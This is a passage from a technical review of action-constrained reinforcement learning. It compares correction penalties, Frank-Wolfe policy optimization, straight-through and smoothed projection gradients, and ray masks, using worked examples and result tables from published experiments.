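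| Task | Penalty | None | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | reward | −11.5 ± 7.2 | −13.2 ± 8.2 | −29.3 ± 19.4 | −23.3 ± 21.2 | −45.5 ± 23.7 |
| Pendulum | distance | −10.5 ± 7.4 | −8.1 ± 6.2 | −8.8 ± 6.2 | −8.3 ± 6.8 | −8.5 ± 6.3 |
| Pendulum | critic | −10.5 ± 7.4 | −8.7 ± 6.2 | −7.6 ± 6.0 | −9.6 ± 7.1 | −7.5 ± 5.7 |
| Quadrotor | reward | −49.4 ± 6.8 | −49.8 ± 12.4 | −43.8 ± 13.7 | −43.3 ± 16.7 | −42.8 ± 11.8 |
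| Quadrotor | distance | −66.3 ± 16.8 | −66.9 ± 17.4 | −59.1 ± 18.7 | −50.0 ± 7.7 | −49.3 ± 5.7 |
| Quadrotor | critic | −66.3 ± 16.8 | −62.5 ± 13.0 | −53.5 ± 17.5 | −54.2 ± 16.7 | −44.3 ± 10.3 |
| Navigation | reward | −34.2 ± 20.1 | −34.2 ± 20.1 | −32.7 ± 20.7 | −39.1 ± 16.6 | −48.1 ± 15.9 |
| Navigation | distance | −51.3 ± 23.0 | −26.3 ± 20.1 | −26.1 ± 18.2 | −28.2 ± 17.5 | −28.9 ± 19.7 |
| Navigation | critic | −51.3 ± 23.0 | −31.7 ± 20.4 | −31.0 ± 19.2 | −36.1 ± 19.3 | −42.0 ± 17.7 |
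| Energy system | reward | −16.1 ± 8.8 | −18.7 ± 8.8 | −20.0 ± 8.7 | −23.1 ± 12.0 | −20.9 ± 8.0 |
| Energy system | distance | −26.5 ± 19.3 | −21.6 ± 15.5 | −15.6 ± 7.1 | −13.6 ± 5.9 | −18.4 ± 13.9 |
| Energy system | critic | −26.5 ± 19.3 | −14.6 ± 6.5 | −12.7 ± 4.6 | −14.4 ± 6.2 | −12.6 ± 5.1 |

With the projection in the policy, both remedies raised the mean return in 31 of 32 settings, all except the smallest distance penalty on the quadrotor. At the better penalty weights, the spread also shrank considerably on the quadrotor and the energy system, which fits the reported observation that the penalties prevented many of the failed runs. However, many differences between the two remedies are far smaller than the standard deviations, and on the pendulum the differences are too small to show which remedy is better.

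The larger gaps mostly correspond to where the best action lies. On the quadrotor, where the best action is usually safe, the penalty critic had the higher return. In the navigation task, the best safe action lies on the boundary, so reaching the boundary is enough, and the distance penalty did better at every weight. The penalty critic's return there fell as the weight grew. A plausible reason is that the robot has to pass close to obstacles, where corrections are frequent, and a strong penalty on future corrections discourages that route.

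The reward penalty was less reliable. It helped on the quadrotor but lowered the return on the pendulum and the energy system at every penalty weight. The pendulum policy needed almost no corrections even without the penalty, so the penalty had little to improve.

With the better of the two remedies and a suitable weight, projection in the policy did at least as well as projection in the environment. In the statistical tests of Markgraf and colleagues, one of the two remedies always did at least as well as the reward penalty. That comparison uses the weight that gave each method its best test results, which favours methods whose results vary a lot with the weight.

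#### Higher returns without fewer corrections

Corrections do not follow the same pattern as returns. Without a penalty, the projection in the policy corrected 4.1 steps per episode on the pendulum and 199.7 on the quadrotor.

| Task | Penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | distance | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 2.5 ± 4.2 | 1.4 ± 1.5 | 18.6 ± 34.7 |
| Pendulum | critic | 5.5 ± 18.2 | 8.9 ± 18.3 | 13.1 ± 27.3 | 16.5 ± 25.8 |
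| Quadrotor | reward | 170.1 ± 48.9 | 64.2 ± 46.7 | 65.6 ± 61.0 | 45.9 ± 40.8 |
| Quadrotor | distance | 199.0 ± 1.5 | 170.4 ± 51.1 | 181.8 ± 37.0 | 192.5 ± 21.7 |
| Quadrotor | critic | 192.6 ± 23.8 | 145.3 ± 49.2 | 141.8 ± 58.8 | 134.9 ± 53.0 |

The distance penalty raised the quadrotor's return from −66.3 to −49.3 at w = 2, but the projection still corrected about 193 of 200 steps. This count includes corrections of any size, so it doesn't show how close the proposals came to the boundary. Proposals that stopped just outside it would produce the same count, but they would not explain the higher return, because moving a proposal along the normal leaves the executed action unchanged. The gain must come from something else, such as shared parameters or proposals that crossed the boundary during training.

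On the pendulum, the penalty critic increased the number of corrections at every weight w, although it was meant to reduce them. The return still improved. The increase in corrections may be partly due to squaring the penalty, since sixteen corrections of size 0.1 add a total penalty of 0.16w, while one correction of size 1 adds w. The large spreads also suggest that a few episodes with many corrections dominate the average.

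In the energy system, by contrast, the reward penalty cut the corrections from 17.2 to zero at the two largest weights, but the return fell. The penalty critic left between 11 and 15 corrections per episode and achieved the best returns.

#### Stochastic policies and simulators

For A2C, the reward penalty and the penalty critic are also equivalent, so they should give the same updates. Markgraf and colleagues apply the distance penalty to the mean of the policy's Gaussian. On the pendulum, this worked at every weight, with returns of about −7 to −8, while the reward penalty had returns of −24.6 ± 40.6 at w = 0.5 and −156.4 ± 64.0 at w = 2. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty did better, with returns of about −50 to −53, compared with −59 to −68 for the penalty on the mean.

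In the navigation task, every penalty made A2C worse. The return fell from −19.5 without a penalty to −56.1 with a reward penalty of weight 2, and the projection corrected all 100 steps instead of 57. For the energy system, the published A2C figures for the distance penalty are identical to the TD3 figures, probably because of a copying error, so they are not usable as evidence.

Walter and colleagues added the distance penalty to SHAC. On the pendulum, one run in ten got stuck with the penalty and two in ten without it, but that difference is not evidence by itself. The learning curves, which were on par with those of unprotected training even on the quadrotor, are more informative. They suspect that the penalty weight was too small, because the stuck runs still needed more corrections than the others, but they did not test a larger weight.

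### Choosing the weight

In principle, a distance penalty of any weight leaves the best attainable return unchanged. Replacing each of the best policy's proposals with its projection sends the system the same actions and makes the penalty zero. Since a penalty can only lower a policy's score, no other policy can do better. The same argument applies to a reward penalty.

Penalties change the values of policies that propose unsafe actions, but the best return stays the same if the network can represent the projected version of the best policy. Markgraf and colleagues, by contrast, describe the penalties as changing the goal of training, and write that the distance penalty breaks the equality of the two optimal value functions.

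The penalty weight matters much more when the objective has no projection. Suppose the best action is (2, 1), the limit on u1 is 1, and the critic evaluates the proposal itself. A squared penalty with weight w then puts the optimum at u1 = (2 + w)/(1 + w), which is 1.5 for w = 1 and 1.09 for w = 10, and exceeds the limit for every finite w. A penalty proportional to the excess puts the optimum exactly at the limit once its weight is at least 2, the critic's slope there.

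Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, use this second kind, called an exact penalty. Their policy minimises

−q(x, u) + κ · max(0, q_c(x, u) − δ),

where q_c is a learned estimate of future safety costs and δ is the permitted level. They state that a finite κ preserves the constrained optimum if it is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier, the number that measures how much reward a constraint costs at the margin. That number is hard to estimate and may be infinite in very dangerous states. Zhang and colleagues therefore set κ to 5 for all tasks and correct the remaining unsafe actions afterwards.

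Two limits of real policies weaken the argument that the weight does not matter. The first is shared parameters. Take again the policy u = θx with the limit |u| ≤ 1. In state x = 1 the proposal starts at 3, and in state x = 0.2 the best action is 0.5, which requires θ = 2.5. If training minimises the squared error in the second state plus the distance penalty in the first, the solution is

θ = (0.2 + 2w)/(0.08 + 2w).

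For w = 0.1, this gives θ = 1.43. The first proposal is still outside the limit, and the action in the second state drops from 0.5 to 0.29, although it was already safe. For w = 1, the first proposal comes within 0.06 of the limit, but the second action drops to 0.21. A large network is more flexible, but the same conflict can arise whenever it cannot fit all states at once.

The second limitation comes from the noise in a stochastic policy. If the best action is (2, 1), the projection maps every sample of u1 above 1 to the best safe action, so without a penalty, noise on that side does not lower the reward. A reward penalty lowers the reward for those samples. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the best mean is 0.28 outside the boundary for w = 1. For w = 10, it is 0.24 inside, so most samples fall short of the best safe action. Applying the distance penalty only to the mean avoids this effect.

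The published weights range from 0.01 for the four-legged robot to 10 for the heating system. They do not transfer between systems, because the penalty depends on the units of the action and is traded off against a return that has its own scale. For example, expressing an action as a percentage instead of a fraction multiplies its squared distance by 10,000.

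## Updating the policy without the projection's derivative

A distance penalty makes up for what the projection's Jacobian removes from the gradient. Other methods still project every proposed action before execution, but they leave the Jacobian out of the policy update by not passing the critic's gradient back through the projection. Whether this works depends on where they evaluate the critic's gradient and how they use it to change the proposal.

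### Gradients at the proposal and at the executed action

The simplest method trains the critic on executed actions but updates the policy using the critic's gradient at the proposed action. It is the weak baseline in experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Kasaura and colleagues.

In the rectangle example, the formula for q has a slope of (−5, 2) at the proposal (3, 0), which would lead straight to the best action. But the training data contain only safe actions, so they do not determine the critic's slope at (3, 0). The function

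q(u) + 10 · max(u1 − 1, 0)

makes the same predictions for every safe action and fits the data equally well. Its slope at (3, 0) is (5, 2), which pushes the proposal further out.

Kasaura and colleagues compared this baseline with TD3 critics trained on proposals, under limits that depend on the joint angles. The table gives average rewards and standard errors.

| Robot | Critic trained on executed actions | Same, with a violation penalty | Critic trained on proposals |
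|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.35 ± 2.34 | 18.51 ± 0.26 | 15.95 ± 1.29 |
| Hopper | 987 ± 78 | 2,245 ± 233 | 3,179 ± 30 |
| Walker2d | 856 ± 70 | 931 ± 113 | 3,959 ± 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,668 ± 282 | 9,853 ± 367 | 9,780 ± 403 |

The baseline failed on three of the four robots. Adding the penalty fixed the failure on Reacher, presumably by keeping proposals close to actions for which the critic had data, but hardly helped on Walker2d. The methods below avoid the problem by evaluating the critic's gradient at the executed action.

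### Frank-Wolfe policy optimization

The Frank-Wolfe method, published in 1956, maximises a function over a convex set without ever leaving the set. Lin and colleagues adapted it to neural policies and called the result Neural Frank-Wolfe Policy Optimization, or NFWPO. For each state in a batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. It projects the proposal u to the executed action ū.
2. It computes the critic's gradient g at ū.
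3. It finds the safe action c that is best aligned with the gradient, meaning the one that maximises gᵀc.
4. It takes a step from ū towards c, which gives the reference action ã = ū + α(c − ū), with α between 0 and 1. Because the safe action set is convex, ã is safe.
5. It takes one gradient step on the squared error ‖πθ(x) − ã‖², treating ã as a fixed target.

In the rectangle example, the proposal (3, 0) projects to (1, 0), where the gradient is (−1, 2). The safe action best aligned with this gradient is the corner (−1, 2). With α = 0.1, the reference action is (0.8, 0.2). The table shows how the proposal changes when each regression step moves it halfway to the reference.

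| Update | Proposal | Executed action | Reference action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | −1.25 |
| 1 | (1.9, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.29) | −1.06 |
| 2 | (1.35, 0.20) | (1, 0.20) | (0.8, 0.38) | −0.90 |
| 3 | (1.08, 0.29) | (1, 0.29) | (0.8, 0.46) | −0.76 |
| 4 | (0.94, 0.37) | (0.94, 0.37) | (0.74, 0.53) | −0.59 |

After four updates, the proposal is inside the rectangle. The method also works at the corner (1, 2), where the exact Jacobian is zero. The proposal (3, 3) projects to this corner, but the reference action is (0.8, 1.6).

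The gradient of the regression loss explains why the proposal does not stop at the boundary:

2(u − ã) = 2(u − ū) − 2α(c − ū).

The first term is the gradient of a distance penalty with weight 1. The second adds a push towards c. The proposal stops moving only if the two terms cancel, which requires u − ū = α(c − ū). The correction u − ū points out of the safe action set and c − ū does not, so the two sides can be equal only if both are zero. The proposal can therefore stop only where it is safe and no other safe action is better aligned with the gradient. If q is concave, such a proposal is the best safe action.

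With a fixed α, the steps do not shrink as the gradient does, because the choice of c depends on the gradient's direction but not its length. Near the best action (0.5, 1), the target switches between corners of the rectangle, and the proposal keeps overshooting, by up to 0.075 in the first component and 0.15 in the second with the settings above. A smaller α reduces the overshoot but slows down training.

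Lin and colleagues also prove that NFWPO is equivalent to DDPG if there are no action constraints. This requires a convention for choosing c, because gᵀc has no maximum on an unbounded set. If c is restricted to a ball around the current action, the maximizing c makes c − ū parallel to g, and the update follows the critic's gradient with a fixed step length.

### Convergence for a table of actions

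The convergence proof covers a simpler version without a neural network. The policy is a table with one freely adjustable action a for each of finitely many states. Training starts with safe actions and moves each one directly towards c, so it never needs a projection. Progress is measured by the Frank-Wolfe gap,

G(x) = gᵀ(c − a),

which is zero exactly when no small step within the safe action set raises the critic's estimate to first order. At (1, 0) in the rectangle, the gap is 6. At (1, 1) it is 2 if the best action is (0.5, 1) and 0 if the best action is (2, 1), so it separates two cases in which the projected gradient is the same.

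Lin and colleagues assume that

- the safe action sets are convex, closed and bounded;
- every state has a positive probability of being the starting state;
- rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the action;
- the algorithm knows the exact value function of the current policy.

The step size must be proportional to the gap, α = (1 − γ) μ_min G(x) / (L D²), where μ_min is the smallest starting probability, D is the diameter of the safe action set and L measures how quickly the gradient of the expected return can change. Under these conditions, the policy never gets worse in any state. If Gₖ² is the sum of the squared gaps of all states at update k, then

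G₀² + G₁² + G₂² + … ≤ 2LD² / ((1 − γ)³ μ_min²),

with D now the largest diameter. The smallest gap found in T updates therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

The theorem guarantees a stationary point, which may not be the best policy. Its bound is also very loose. For γ = 0.99 and 100 equally likely starting states, the right-hand side is 2 · 10¹⁰ · LD². More importantly, the neural version breaks several of the theorem's assumptions, since it uses a learned critic, a fixed α and parameters that all states share.

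### Results in 2021

The table shows the average returns that Lin and colleagues reported in 2021, with five seeds per method. The "reward penalty" column shows the weak baseline with the distance to the safe action set subtracted from the reward. SAC projects its actions before executing them.

| Task | Frank-Wolfe | Differentiable projection | Reward penalty | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, 3 stations | −1,673 | – | −2,308 | – |
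| Bike sharing, 5 stations | −15,132 | −16,686 | −16,123 | – |
| Network routing | 13,771 | 1,668 | 9,010 | – |
| Reacher | −4.76 | −7.25 | −8.66 | −10.50 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,513 | 1,399 | 3,065 | 4,874 |

Lin and colleagues used the table version for the task with three stations, where they could compute the optimal policy for comparison. The Frank-Wolfe policy came close to the optimal policy much sooner than the baselines did. Lin and colleagues attribute the baselines' slow learning to critic gradients evaluated at unsafe proposals.

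They also counted how often proposed actions broke the constraints before projection. On HalfCheetah, the rate was 3% of steps with NFWPO, about 15% with FOCOPS (a method for limits on long-term costs), and more than 75% with SAC, PPO and TRPO. On Reacher, SAC, PPO and TRPO proposed unsafe actions at almost every step. In the bike-sharing and network tasks, most NFWPO proposals were already safe. NFWPO's low violation rates are to be expected, since it regresses the policy onto safe targets.

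However, frequent violations did not always mean a low return. SAC had the second-highest return on HalfCheetah even though more than three quarters of its proposed actions were unsafe.

*Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Frame-Level Bit Allocation in HEVC/H.265* (2022) applies NFWPO to video compression, where a policy decides how many bits each frame gets. One critic estimates the bit rate and defines the allowed actions, and a second estimates image quality and supplies the gradient. The method beat earlier methods that combined the two goals in a single critic or alternated between two critics. This result shows that the algorithm is useful outside its original tasks, but not how it compares with a differentiable projection.

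### A mixed replication

Kasaura and colleagues included a TD3 version of NFWPO in their benchmark. The Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah rows give results for batches of 16, the only size at which they ran all three methods.

| Robot and limit | Frank-Wolfe | Projection in the policy | Projection in the environment, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, torque in a disc | 19.70 ± 0.33 | 19.12 ± 0.30 | 19.70 ± 0.30 |
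| Reacher, power 3 | 18.44 ± 0.21 | 16.48 ± 0.60 | 17.15 ± 0.36 |
| HalfCheetah, power 20 | 5,984 ± 319 | 7,053 ± 239 | 6,787 ± 378 |
| Hopper, positive power 10 | 3,041 ± 52 | 3,154 ± 122 | 3,247 ± 62 |
| Walker2d, positive power 10 | 3,644 ± 128 | 2,837 ± 431 | 3,767 ± 246 |

On HalfCheetah, under the same power limit as in 2021, the differentiable projection now came out ahead. Larger batches did not help NFWPO much there. It reached 6,213 with the tuned batch size, against 8,475 for projection in the environment with a penalty. On Hopper with two limits, NFWPO reached 1,785, against 3,261.

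NFWPO did well on Reacher, but it also scored higher than plain TD3 there without any additional constraint. With each torque limited only to its usual range of −1 to 1, NFWPO scored 18.47 ± 0.22 and TD3 scored 17.57 ± 0.27. At least part of NFWPO's advantage on Reacher therefore seems to come from something other than avoiding the zero-gradient effect.

The benchmark may have tested a slightly different algorithm. Kasaura and colleagues write the reference action as Φ(u + α(c − ū)), which shifts the original proposal and then projects the result. In the rectangle, this moves (3, 0) to (2.8, 0.2) and then projects it to (1, 0.2), which is on the boundary. The reference action lies inside the rectangle only when the proposal exceeds the limit by less than 0.2. If their code follows this formula, it loses part of the inward push. In their tests, squashing kept proposals fairly close to the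 safe set, which would have limited the difference.

NFWPO is also slow because, for every state in the batch, it has to compute a projection and solve a second optimisation problem to find c. Kasaura and colleagues found that its running time grew considerably with the batch size.

### The straight-through gradient

A cheaper method replaces the Jacobian with the identity matrix. The program projects the proposal as usual, evaluates the critic's gradient at the executed action, and passes it back to the proposal unchanged:

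u ← u + η g(ū).

This is the straight-through gradient, which some ray masks also use. In the rectangle example, with η = 1/4 and a proposal that starts at (3, 0), each update lowers u1 by 0.25 and halves the distance between u2 and 1. The proposal reaches the boundary after eight updates and moves inside on the ninth. The inward push does not fade near the boundary, as it does with a distance penalty.

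On a flat face, a small straight-through update initially moves the executed action exactly as the true gradient would. Let J be the projection's Jacobian, g the gradient with respect to the executed action, and η the step size. The true gradient moves the proposal by ηJg, and the straight-through gradient moves it by ηg. The projection then multiplies this movement by J. Since J² = J on a flat face, the executed action moves by ηJg in both cases. The straight-through update also moves the proposal along the face's normal, but this doesn't affect the executed action until the proposal reaches the constraint set.

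On a curved boundary, the straight-through gradient moves the executed action along the boundary faster than the true Jacobian does. For a proposal of length 1 projected onto the two-joint robot's torque disc, the true Jacobian passes 22% of the tangential gradient back to the proposal. The projection then passes 22% of the proposal's resulting movement on to the executed action, which leaves 5% of the original effect. The straight-through gradient skips the first reduction, so 22% remains.

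#### Outward drift

The updates can also move the proposal away from the best action. If the best action is (2, 1), the proposal (3, 1) projects to the best safe action (1, 1), where the critic's gradient is (2, 0). Each update raises u1 by 0.5. After 100 updates the proposal is (53, 1), but the executed action is still (1, 1).

The drift is harmless as long as the critic's estimate stays the same. But suppose the critic overestimated unsafe directions early on, and further training moves the best action to (0.5, 1). The gradient at (1, 1) is then (−1, 0), and the proposal needs 208 updates to get back to the boundary. Control engineers call a similar effect integrator windup, where a controller keeps accumulating error while a motor is at its limit.

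Bounding the network's output limits the drift. If u1 cannot exceed 4, returning takes 12 updates. But a smooth squashing function is nearly flat close to its bounds, so it can also make the gradient vanish. In this example, a distance penalty with weight w stops the drift at an excess of 1/w. NFWPO does not need a separate remedy because its reference action is always safe.

### When the straight-through gradient converges

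If each state has its own free action vector and the critic is fixed, the straight-through update is lazy projected gradient ascent, which keeps the unprojected point u and adds the next gradient to it. Ordinary projected gradient ascent replaces u with its projection after every step, so u cannot drift away from the feasible set.

The lazy version never lowers the value if the steps are small enough. Applying the projection inequality from Li's paper to two successive proposals gives

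η gᵀ(ūₖ₊₁ − ūₖ) ≥ ‖ūₖ₊₁ − ūₖ‖².

If the gradient of q changes by at most L times the distance between two actions, it follows that

q(ūₖ₊₁) ≥ q(ūₖ) + (1/η − L/2) ‖ūₖ₊₁ − ūₖ‖².

*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) proves the same inequality for the ordinary version with η ≤ 1/L. In that version, a zero-length step means the algorithm has reached a stationary point. The lazy version can take a zero-length step before reaching one, because the executed action can stay fixed while the proposal moves back toward the feasible set.

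For a concave q, the lazy version also reaches the best safe action u*. The proof tracks the quantity

Vₖ = ½‖uₖ − u*‖² − ½‖uₖ − ūₖ‖²,

which is never negative. If η ≤ 1/L, each update lowers it by at least η times the remaining gap q(u*) − q(ūₖ₊₁). Since the gaps never grow, the gap after K updates is at most

V₀ / (ηK).

In the rectangle, V₀ = 1.625 and the bound is 6.5/K. For proposals further out along the same line, V₀ increases linearly with the excess, so they take longer to return but still do.

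Reinforcement learning does not satisfy these conditions, because the critic changes along with the policy and the return is generally not concave in the policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a property called gradient domination instead of concavity, but its guarantee covers only the ordinary version and only policies that are tables of probabilities over finitely many actions. The guarantee applies to the best policy found during training.

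#### Shared parameters

The requirement that each state have its own action vector is essential. For the earlier policy u = θx with the limit |u| ≤ 1, suppose the best action is 2 in state x = 1 and 0.3 in state x = 0.2, with squared-error values as before. At θ = 1.5, the executed actions are 1 and 0.3, which are the best safe actions for these states. With the true Jacobian, the first state contributes no gradient, and training stays at θ = 1.5.

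With the straight-through gradient, the first state contributes +2, because the critic's value estimate there still increases with the action. This contribution should be zero, but it outweighs the second state's useful gradient, so θ rises. Even when θ reaches 5 and the second action hits its limit, the second state contributes only −0.28. By then, training has raised the second action from 0.3 to 1, which lowers the value in that state by 0.49 without any gain in the first.

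*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* approximates ordinary projected gradient descent with a network. After each step that improves performance, the method takes several regression steps that move the network's outputs towards their projections, which are held fixed. Under suitable conditions on how the outputs share parameters, the error shrinks geometrically, so the number of regression steps needs to grow only logarithmically over training. This applies the projection to the network itself, so its proposed actions cannot drift far from their projections.

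#### A direct test on a four-legged robot

Cinun and Hu tested the straight-through gradient on a simulated robot that learned with soft actor-critic to cross rooms full of obstacles. In the identity version, they replaced the Jacobian of the safety filter's projection with the identity but kept the projection itself and all other derivatives. They evaluated the identity version and the unmodified version, with the filter on, on maps that differed increasingly from the training maps. The "correction penalty" subtracts 0.05 times the squared correction from the reward.

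| Test maps | Correction penalty | Success, exact Jacobian | Success, identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More obstacles | yes | 98.8% | 89.8% |
| More obstacles | no | 95.6% | 76.8% |
| Narrower passages | yes | 88.6% | 41.6% |
| Narrower passages | no | 94.4% | 9.0% |
| New shapes, tightest gaps | yes | 61.4% | 6.2% |
| New shapes, tightest gaps | no | 76.2% | 2.0% |

The exact Jacobian did better in every row. The penalty helped the identity version on all maps, but lowered success with the exact Jacobian on the two harder maps. Outward drift would explain this pattern, because a penalty on corrections helps a policy more if it drifts. Cinun and Hu do not report how far the proposals were from the safe set, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

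All failures of the identity version were collisions, falls or contacts with the outer wall. The filter could not prevent them because it updates only ten times per second, uses a simplified model of the robot, and clips the command after the projection. The experiment therefore also measures how well each policy performs with an imperfect filter. The reported spreads are across evaluation seeds, so they don't measure variation between training runs, but the differences on the harder maps are very large.

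Helm and colleagues' supply planner supports the same conclusion, since its training diverged without the projection's derivatives. Even when the projection's Jacobian is missing some directions, it keeps irrelevant gradients out of the shared parameters.

### Smoothing the projection

Smoothing changes the derivative less drastically. *SAGE* replaces the exact constraints with a penalty inside the projection. With one constraint nᵀv ≤ b, it computes the v that minimises

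½‖v − u‖² + (κ/2) · max(nᵀv − b, 0)².

If the proposal exceeds the limit by e, the solution exceeds it by e/(1 + κ), and the normal component of the gradient is also multiplied by 1/(1 + κ). For κ = 9, the proposal (3, 0) moves to (1.2, 0), and 10% of the normal component remains. *SAGE* raises κ during training, which brings the solution closer to the safe action set but also weakens the gradient the method was meant to preserve.

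#### A method from decision-focused learning

The zero-gradient effect also occurs in decision-focused learning, where a model's prediction is the input to an optimisation problem. For example, an investor predicts the returns of several shares and then computes the best portfolio for that prediction. The model is trained on the quality of the final decision, so the gradient has to pass through the optimisation. In *You Shall Pass*, Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt (2023) prove that this gradient vanishes whenever the gradient of the true objective is a combination of the active constraints' normals. They assume strict complementary slackness, as Walter and colleagues do for zonotopes.

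Their remedy has two parts. They first replace the optimisation problem with a closest-point projection, so the model outputs a point û and the decision is Φ(û). The prediction then plays the role of the proposal and the decision that of the executed action. Next, they compute the derivative as if the allowed set were a ball that touches the decision, with its normal along the correction û − Φ(û). The decision itself still comes from the exact set. If m is the correction scaled to length 1, the substitute Jacobian is

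I − mmᵀ.

This matrix removes one direction from the gradient, however many constraints are active. Projecting onto an actual ball of radius r at distance t from the proposal would also multiply the gradient's components in the other directions by r/(r + t). Veviurko and colleagues overlook this factor when they state that the radius has no influence. Their algorithm uses the matrix without it, as for a flat boundary. The factor would only rescale the gradient in each state, without changing its direction.

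At the rectangle's corner, the correction for the proposal (3, 3) is (2, 1), and the critic's gradient at (1, 2) is (−1, −2). The exact Jacobian reduces this gradient to (0, 0), while the substitute turns it into (0.6, −1.2). After three updates with η = 1/4, the proposal is about (3.34, 1.87) and projects to the right side of the rectangle. It then moves towards (3, 1) or a point further right, and the executed action approaches (1, 1). Because the method still removes the direction that leads into the feasible set, Veviurko and colleagues add a distance penalty.

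They prove that a sufficiently small step never makes the decision worse. On flat faces, the same argument applies as for the straight-through gradient, because J(I − mmᵀ) = J. Unlike the straight-through gradient, smoothing removes movement along the correction, so it avoids the outward drift in the example whose best action is (2, 1).

In portfolio experiments, the smoothed method beat both the exact derivative of the original problem and the exact derivative of the projection. When the investor cared little about risk, they set the penalty's weight to zero, so smoothing alone accounts for the improvement over the plain projection. In a harder version with a non-quadratic objective, they measured the normalised regret, the shortfall from the best possible decision:

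| Derivative | Regret | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem, exact | 0.834 ± 0.120 | 7,965 s |
| Projection, exact | 0.506 ± 0.009 | 762 s |
| Projection, smoothed | 0.438 ± 0.009 | 801 s |

On problems with a linear objective, including power-flow and knapsack tasks, smoothing performed about as well as specialised methods.

The substitute Jacobian also applies, unchanged, when the projection is part of the policy. Computing it requires only the proposed and executed actions, so a program doesn't have to differentiate through the solver, though it still has to solve the projection for every state in the batch. The benefit should be largest where proposals often violate several constraints at once, because with one active flat constraint the substitute equals the exact Jacobian.

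The performance results are harder to transfer to policy training. In the portfolio task, the true objective is known during training, and one decision does not affect the next. A policy relies on a learned critic, and its actions determine which states it sees later. At corners, the substitute also keeps gradient directions that the exact Jacobian would remove. Those directions can free a stuck proposal, but because states share parameters, they can also disturb the actions in other states, as the identity does.

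## Maps and policies that stay inside the safe set

Penalties and substitute derivatives fix the gradient but keep the closest-point projection. Other methods replace the projection with either a map that sends different proposals to different actions or a policy that samples only safe actions.

### Why a one-to-one map must move safe actions

Suppose an action is a single number, the safe actions lie between −1 and 1, and the policy can propose anything between −4 and 4. Suppose also that a map from proposed to executed actions leaves safe actions unchanged, and that the executed action never decreases as the proposal increases. Then the map sends 1 to 1 and every proposal above 1 to at least 1. Safety allows at most 1, so the map is constant from 1 to 4 and its slope there is zero. The same argument applies below −1, so the only safe map with these properties is the closest-point projection.

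A continuous map can avoid the flat part by reflecting proposals back into the safe set, for example by mapping a proposal u between 1 and 3 to 2 − u. The proposal 1.5 then leads to the action 0.5, and the slope is −1. The gradient reaches the policy with its sign reversed, which is correct because the executed action rises when the proposal falls. But the proposals 0.5 and 1.5 now lead to the same action. If the network learns to output 0.5 in one state and 1.5 in a similar one, its output passes through 1 in the states between them, where the system receives the boundary action.

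The same trade-off holds in any number of dimensions. If a map into the safe set leaves every safe action unchanged, it must send each unsafe action to the same place as some safe action. A one-to-one map must therefore move some safe actions. This does not lower the best attainable return as long as the map still reaches every safe action, but the network's output no longer equals the executed action. If the safe set changes from state to state, the network has to learn those changes to keep the executed action constant.

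### The linear ray mask

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, shrink the whole range of proposals along rays from a centre c of the safe set:

g(u) = c + (λ_S / λ_A) (u − c).

Here λ_S is the distance from c to the boundary of the safe action set in the direction of u, and λ_A is the distance in the same direction to the edge of the range of proposals. So a proposal halfway to the edge of the range maps to an action halfway to the boundary of the safe set.

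In the rectangle example, proposals range over |u1|, |u2| ≤ 4 and the centre is (0, 0). The ray through (3, 0) leaves the rectangle at distance 1 and the range at distance 4, so the mask divides the proposal by 4 and the system receives (0.75, 0). The ratio is the same for all nearby proposals, so the Jacobian is a quarter of the identity matrix. The critic's gradient at (0.75, 0) is (−0.5, 2), and the policy receives (−0.125, 0.5). The first component is small but points towards the best action. The mask maps the proposal (3.5, 2.5) to (0.875, 0.625) and again passes on a quarter of the critic's gradient, whereas the projection passes on none.

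The mask multiplies both the gradient and the resulting movement of the proposal by a quarter, so the executed action moves a sixteenth as far as it would without the mask. With steps of a quarter of the gradient, as before, the value passes −0.25, the level at which training with the projection stops, after 23 updates, and training continues towards the best action.

A step size sixteen times as large would offset the reduction here, but it would be four times too large where |u2| is at least twice |u1|, because the mask only halves the proposal there.

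Actions on the boundary are harder to reach with such a map than with the projection. If the best action is (2, 1) and the best safe action is (1, 1), the network has to output (4, 4), a corner of its range, to execute (1, 1). The projection sends any proposal (u1, 1) with u1 ≥ 1 to (1, 1).

The gauge map that Tabas and Zhang (2022) developed for power systems uses similar geometry, and Walter and colleagues describe it as a differentiable one-to-one map. The gauge of a point relative to a set is the scaling factor that brings the set's boundary to the point. The proposal (3, 0) has gauge 0.75 relative to the range of proposals, and its executed action (0.75, 0) has the same gauge relative to the rectangle. The linear ray mask is thus the map that preserves a proposal's gauge and its direction from the centre.

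#### Ray masks with stochastic policies

Stolz and colleagues prove that the log-probability gradient of a stochastic policy needs no correction for the mask, using the same change-of-variables argument that Gros and colleagues used for the projection. With PPO, it therefore makes no difference whether the mask is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment.

The mask still changes what can be learned from the samples, because different samples now lead to different actions. When u1 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average gradient with respect to the mean is −0.00002 with projection and about −0.125 with the linear ray mask.

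Stolz and colleagues tested three such methods with PPO, using ten seeds per task. In Seeker, an agent must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The two quadrotor tasks involve balancing. In Walker2D, a limit on the overall size of the action represents a battery's maximum power. The "replacement" baseline swaps each unsafe action for a random safe one. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations.

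| Method | Seeker | Quadrotor, 2D | Quadrotor, 3D | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −71.03 ± 19.67 | −0.80 ± 0.15 | −1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.19 ± 0.06 |
| Replacement | −60.21 ± 19.98 | −0.25 ± 0.03 | −0.68 ± 0.09 | 235 ± 130 |
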